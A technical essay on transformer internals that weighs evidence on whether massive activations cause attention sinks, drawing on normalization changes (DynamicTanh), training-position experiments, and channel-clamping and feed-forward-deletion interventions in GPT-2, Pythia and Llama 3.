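DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that treats each channel separately. In its usual form,

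$$\mathrm{DyT}(h)_c=\gamma_c\tanh(a\,h_c)+\beta_c ,$$

where $a$, $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ are learned. Take the earlier example of a token with channels of 2,500 and 1,500 and 4,094 channels of 0.2, and let $a=0.5$, $\gamma_c=1$ and $\beta_c=0$. The two huge values both become 1, and the others become about 0.1. Under RMSNorm the two huge channels made up almost the whole vector. Here they supply less than 5% of its squared length, because a large value in one channel does nothing to shrink the rest. Growth is also pointless past a certain size, since a channel of 10 already comes out at 0.9999.

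None of the three changes made the model's predictions worse. The conference version of the paper, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), accordingly calls pre-norm "the key choice that enables the co-occurrence".

### How a sink can form without a massive activation

The table is less decisive than it looks because it has no medians. RMSNorm produces a near-constant vector when a token's largest channels are much larger than its other channels, and a maximum alone can't show whether they are. Suppose a token in the sandwich model has one channel of 520. If its ordinary channels are around 0.2, as in Llama 2 7B, they make up 2.5% of the vector's length and the old mechanism works as before, but it no longer does if they are around 5, because they then make up about half. Even with a largest channel of only 92, ordinary values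 of 0.2 would make up just 14% of the length.

So the sandwich model may simply have smaller massive activations that do the same job.

DynamicTanh provides better evidence that massive activations and attention sinks can be separated, because it disables the mechanism regardless of the medians. Owen and colleagues had already found attention concentrating on a few tokens in a model with this function. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw in their own model's attention patterns that the first token still served as a stable reference point. They attribute this to "alternative strategies", which they do not identify.

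A model with DynamicTanh could form an attention sink without massive activations. Early attention applies a fixed matrix to the first token, and training can use that matrix to give the token a distinctive direction, which need not lie along two channels. If 400 channels hold values of 10 or −10 in a fixed pattern, DynamicTanh turns them into a pattern of ones and minus ones that accounts for over 90% of the vector's squared length, with the remaining channels at 0.2. The key is then nearly constant, and no value comes close to 100. The condition that Súkeník and colleagues derived for a sink also concerns only the angles between normalized vectors.

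The constants $\beta_c$ may also help sinks form. They add the same component to every query, much like the query bias that GPT-2's sink depends on. A Llama-type model with RMSNorm has no such term, which could explain why the DynamicTanh model has more sinks than the baseline. Retraining the DynamicTanh model with every $\beta_c$ fixed at zero would be a simple way to test this.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites V-scale for the same separation, but V-scale acts on the value vectors instead. That such different changes lead to the same result matters more than any one row of the table.

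### Larger activations with fewer sinks

An experiment on text length produced the opposite separation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the range of positions at which they computed the training loss. With a range of 1,024 to 5,120, for example, the model still processes the first 1,023 tokens, but the loss excludes its predictions at those positions.

| Positions with a loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
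|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The row for 1,024 to 5,120 is the cleanest comparison with the baseline, because both models have the same perplexity and about 4,096 positions with a loss. The sink ratio falls from 46.0% to 8.0%, and the largest activation grows elevenfold.

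Sun, Canziani and colleagues interpret this as evidence that sinks serve short-range prediction. They observe that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens. In their account, a head that needs only the last few words gives the first token the attention that distant text would otherwise receive, and a model trained only on long contexts does not need to do this.

The other rows fit that account poorly. If short contexts created the need for sinks, the sink ratio might rise with their share of the training signal. Every loss term comes from a short context in the model trained on positions 1 to 1,024, compared with a quarter in the baseline, yet the sink ratios are nearly equal, at 46.3% and 46.0%. The need could instead be all or nothing, but then having short contexts at a quarter of the positions, or fewer, is enough to create it.

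The argument itself also has a problem. A token at position 4,000 has far more irrelevant text to ignore than one at position 40, so if a sink is a way to ignore distant text, training only on late positions should make the sink more useful.

A more serious problem is that Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed every sink ratio on 64-token texts. The last four models in the table were never trained to make predictions at these positions. Early tokens in such a model matter only for what later tokens can read from them, so training should favor heads that gather information there over heads that idle. The 8.0% figure describes how the first 64 tokens attend to one another, but not whether tokens beyond position 1,024, where the model is trained to predict, attend to a sink.

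The huge activations hint that late tokens still attend to the sink. If they had stopped, the activation should have shrunk on the gradient-sink account. The account also doesn't explain an elevenfold increase, since the number of positions with a loss is the same as in the baseline. Measuring attention from late positions to the first token would settle whether these models lack sinks.

A variant with very small heads avoids this problem because it was trained on all positions. Its sink ratio was only 11.0%, yet its largest activation was still 1,205. But with 512 heads in each layer, the model still has many sinks that a massive activation could support, so large activations without any sinks remain unproven.

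### Erasing the massive activation from a trained model

Experiments on trained models seem to contradict the normalization results. Queipo-de-Llano et al. argue that massive activations produce both attention sinks and compression valleys, in which a text's token vectors become less diverse in the middle layers.

To measure diversity, they stack the vectors of all tokens into a matrix $X$ with one row per token. Its singular values $\sigma_j$ describe how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy is

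$$H(X)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}.$$

It is zero if all the vectors lie along one line and large if they spread evenly over many directions.

One very long row is enough to push this number down. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector $x_0$ and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The value $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest that $\lVert Xv\rVert^2$ can be for any vector $v$ of length one. Choosing $v$ along $x_0$ gives

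$$\sigma_1^2\ \ge\ M+\alpha R,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_1\ \ge\ \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1},\quad c=\frac{M}{R},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with $x_0$. Take the example token with channels of 2,500 and 1,500, followed by 999 tokens whose channels are all about 0.2. Then $c$ is about 52, and at least 98% of the matrix lies along one direction even if $\alpha$ is zero. The entropy can't exceed about 0.3 bits, whereas 1,000 equally important directions would give 10.

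In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, this bound nearly equals the measured entropy. The proof is sound, but it makes the link between massive activations and compression almost purely arithmetic. The entropy in the example would be low however varied the other 999 vectors were, and removing the first row from the matrix would raise it again. A compression valley in this sense is mostly another way to detect a massive activation, and it doesn't show that the model has compressed what it represents about the text.

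The link between massive activations and attention sinks is empirical. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in the length of the start token's vector correlated at −0.9 with changes in entropy, but at only 0.58 with changes in the share of heads with a sink one layer later.

Queipo-de-Llano et al. then intervened. In the layers where the massive activation arises, they deleted what the feed-forward block adds to the start token and kept everything else:

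$$x_0^{(\ell+1)}\leftarrow x_0^{(\ell)}+\mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(x_0).$$

In Llama 3 8B, doing this in the first layer alone kept the start token's vector at most twice as long as the others. The share of heads with a sink fell from between 85% and 100% to zero, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. The paper gives the entropy in bits, but some of its plots show a normalized entropy. Half a bit would still be extreme compression, so these values are probably normalized too. In models that build the massive activation in stages, the intervention had to cover several layers, two in Qwen2 7B and four in Pythia 410M.

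This is strong evidence that Llama 3's sink depends on what its first feed-forward block writes. But that block writes to every channel, so the deletion removes more than the massive activation. Queipo-de-Llano et al. also acknowledge exceptions where the sinks persisted without the compression.

### Clamping three channels in three models

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (July 2026) took the three channels with the largest activations in each of three models and held them at zero or at their median, at every token and after every layer. In Llama 3 8B these were channels 788, 1384 and 4062, the same ones that Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified from the model's weights. The test texts were 128 tokens long and began with a start token.

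| Model | Attention to the start token | Prediction loss | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547 → 0.550 | 3.8 → 8.3 | 1.94 → 2.40 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.640 → 0.713 | 3.4 → 9.2 | 1.63 → 1.14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 → 0.049 | 3.2 → 14.1 | 1.41 → 7.44 |

The last column is a Kreiss constant, which indicates how far differences between tokens can grow before they die out when one applies a head's attention pattern repeatedly. A value of 1 means no growth. The study describes sinks as dampers because heads with strong sinks have values close to 1, and the damping disappears only in Llama, where the sink also disappears.

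The study concludes that the causal direction depends on the architecture. Llama, which uses RMSNorm and full rotary position encoding, produces the attention sink through a narrow set of channels. GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, produce it in some other way.

The study also calls the effect on Llama "surgical", because attention to the current token (0.047 to 0.044) and the previous token (0.046 to 0.040) barely changed. But a head that spread its attention evenly over all visible tokens would give similar numbers. On texts of this length, it would on average give 0.042 to the start token, 0.042 to the current token and 0.035 to the previous one. The entropy of its attention weights would average 3.88, and the study measured 3.84 after clamping, up from 1.37.

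Clamping therefore seems to have flattened nearly all of Llama's attention. If it had only redistributed the sink's share of attention and left other patterns intact, attention to the previous token should have risen to roughly 0.07, but it fell. The clamped model's prediction loss of 14.1 also supports this, since guessing at random among Llama's 128,256 tokens would give only 11.8. Clamping three random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18, but random channels hardly affect the normalization. The intervention by Queipo-de-Llano et al. is better evidence about the sink because it directly changes only the start token's vector.

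The results for GPT-2 and Pythia are more informative, because the sink survived an intervention that badly damaged the model. In Pythia 410M, the three largest channels hold about 99% of the squared length of the sink's vector by the end of training. When they are removed, LayerNorm scales up the rest of the vector about tenfold, which is evidently enough to mark the token. The remaining channels may also explain why Queipo-de-Llano et al. could weaken the sink in the same model by deleting everything that four feed-forward blocks had written to the start token, including the small channels. Their other experiment is harder to reconcile with the clamping result, because they found a general downward trend in Pythia's sinks when they clipped only the largest values.

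*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* found that the sink depends partly on the massive activations. It zeroed the three columns of each key matrix that read the massive channels, and average attention to the first position fell from 0.563 to 0.367. Zeroing three random columns had no effect. LayerNorm can explain why this result differs from the clamping study's. When only the key columns are zeroed, the massive activation is still in the vector when LayerNorm is applied, so the other channels still shrink and nothing makes up for the main component the key has lost. Clamping removes the massive activation before LayerNorm, which then enlarges the other channels.

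Those other channels carry a usable signal because GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position. In the paper's experiment, replacing the first position's vector with the second's reduced attention to the first position to 0.017. The sink in GPT-2 depends mainly on this position signal, and the massive activation amplifies it.

It is doubtful that RMSNorm explains why Llama differs. RMSNorm and LayerNorm respond to a massive activation in almost the same way, and the three models also differ in size, training data and position encoding, with no two differing in just one respect. An explanation at least as plausible is that GPT-2 and Pythia have bias terms in their query projections, while Llama 3 has none. The clamping results also come from only eight texts.

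### Why both sets of results can be true

Deleting a massive activation from a trained model shows only what that model's weights depend on. In a model like Llama, training has aligned the queries with a key built from the massive channels, so the sink fails when they are deleted, and without further training the model can't learn another. A model trained with DynamicTanh never has those channels, so training aligns its queries with something else.

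*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* claims that sinks are a downstream consequence of massive activations. This is plausible for the trained models the paper examined, but it doesn't hold for transformers in general. Results from GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that it doesn't fully hold even for ordinary pre-norm models.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that completely removing the attention sink from a trained model consistently makes the model worse, while moderately weakening the sink improves it. Models trained with gates have almost no sinks, yet they predict as well as the baseline or better. These findings are compatible because the gated models never learned to depend on a sink.

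An easy way to test this explanation would be to clamp the three largest channels in each model. The sinks should disappear in the pre-norm baseline but remain intact in the DynamicTanh model. If they disappeared in both, that would mean the DynamicTanh model still depends on a few channels, but with smaller values.

### The reply from a shared need

All of this is compatible with a common cause. On the strongest version of that view, a massive activation is only the easiest way for a pre-norm model to build the sinks that idle heads need. If the normalization changes, the heads still need sinks, so the model builds them another way. Gates that depend on the current token's vector remove the need for sinks, which eliminates most of the sinks and most of the massive activations.

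The reply accounts for more of the results than the claim that pre-norm merely makes two separate phenomena coincide. If massive activations were only a by-product of pre-norm, gating the attention output should not shrink them by a factor of about 20, because the gated models still use pre-norm.

But this account no longer uses massive activations to explain why sinks exist, only how some models make them. It proposes one need that several mechanisms can meet, so an engineer can't infer from the absence of massive activations that a model has no sinks. The changes to the normalization also leave smaller maxima (92 and 153) than the gates do (186 and 202), so removing the need isn't the only way to get rid of the large values, or the most effective one.

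The defender also has to explain the models trained only on late positions, where the measured sinks disappeared but activations increased elevenfold. A single need cannot shrink and grow at once, so the defender has to assume, for now, that these models do have sinks at positions where nobody measured them. That assumption may well be right.

The gating result doesn't show that massive activations arise directly from the need to output nothing. If they exist only to support sinks, they should vanish whenever sinks become unnecessary, as the simple causal chain also predicts. Adding gates to the DynamicTanh model would test the shared need on its own, because that model has strong sinks and no use for massive activations. If its sinks disappeared too, the need to output nothing would explain them without massive activations playing a part.
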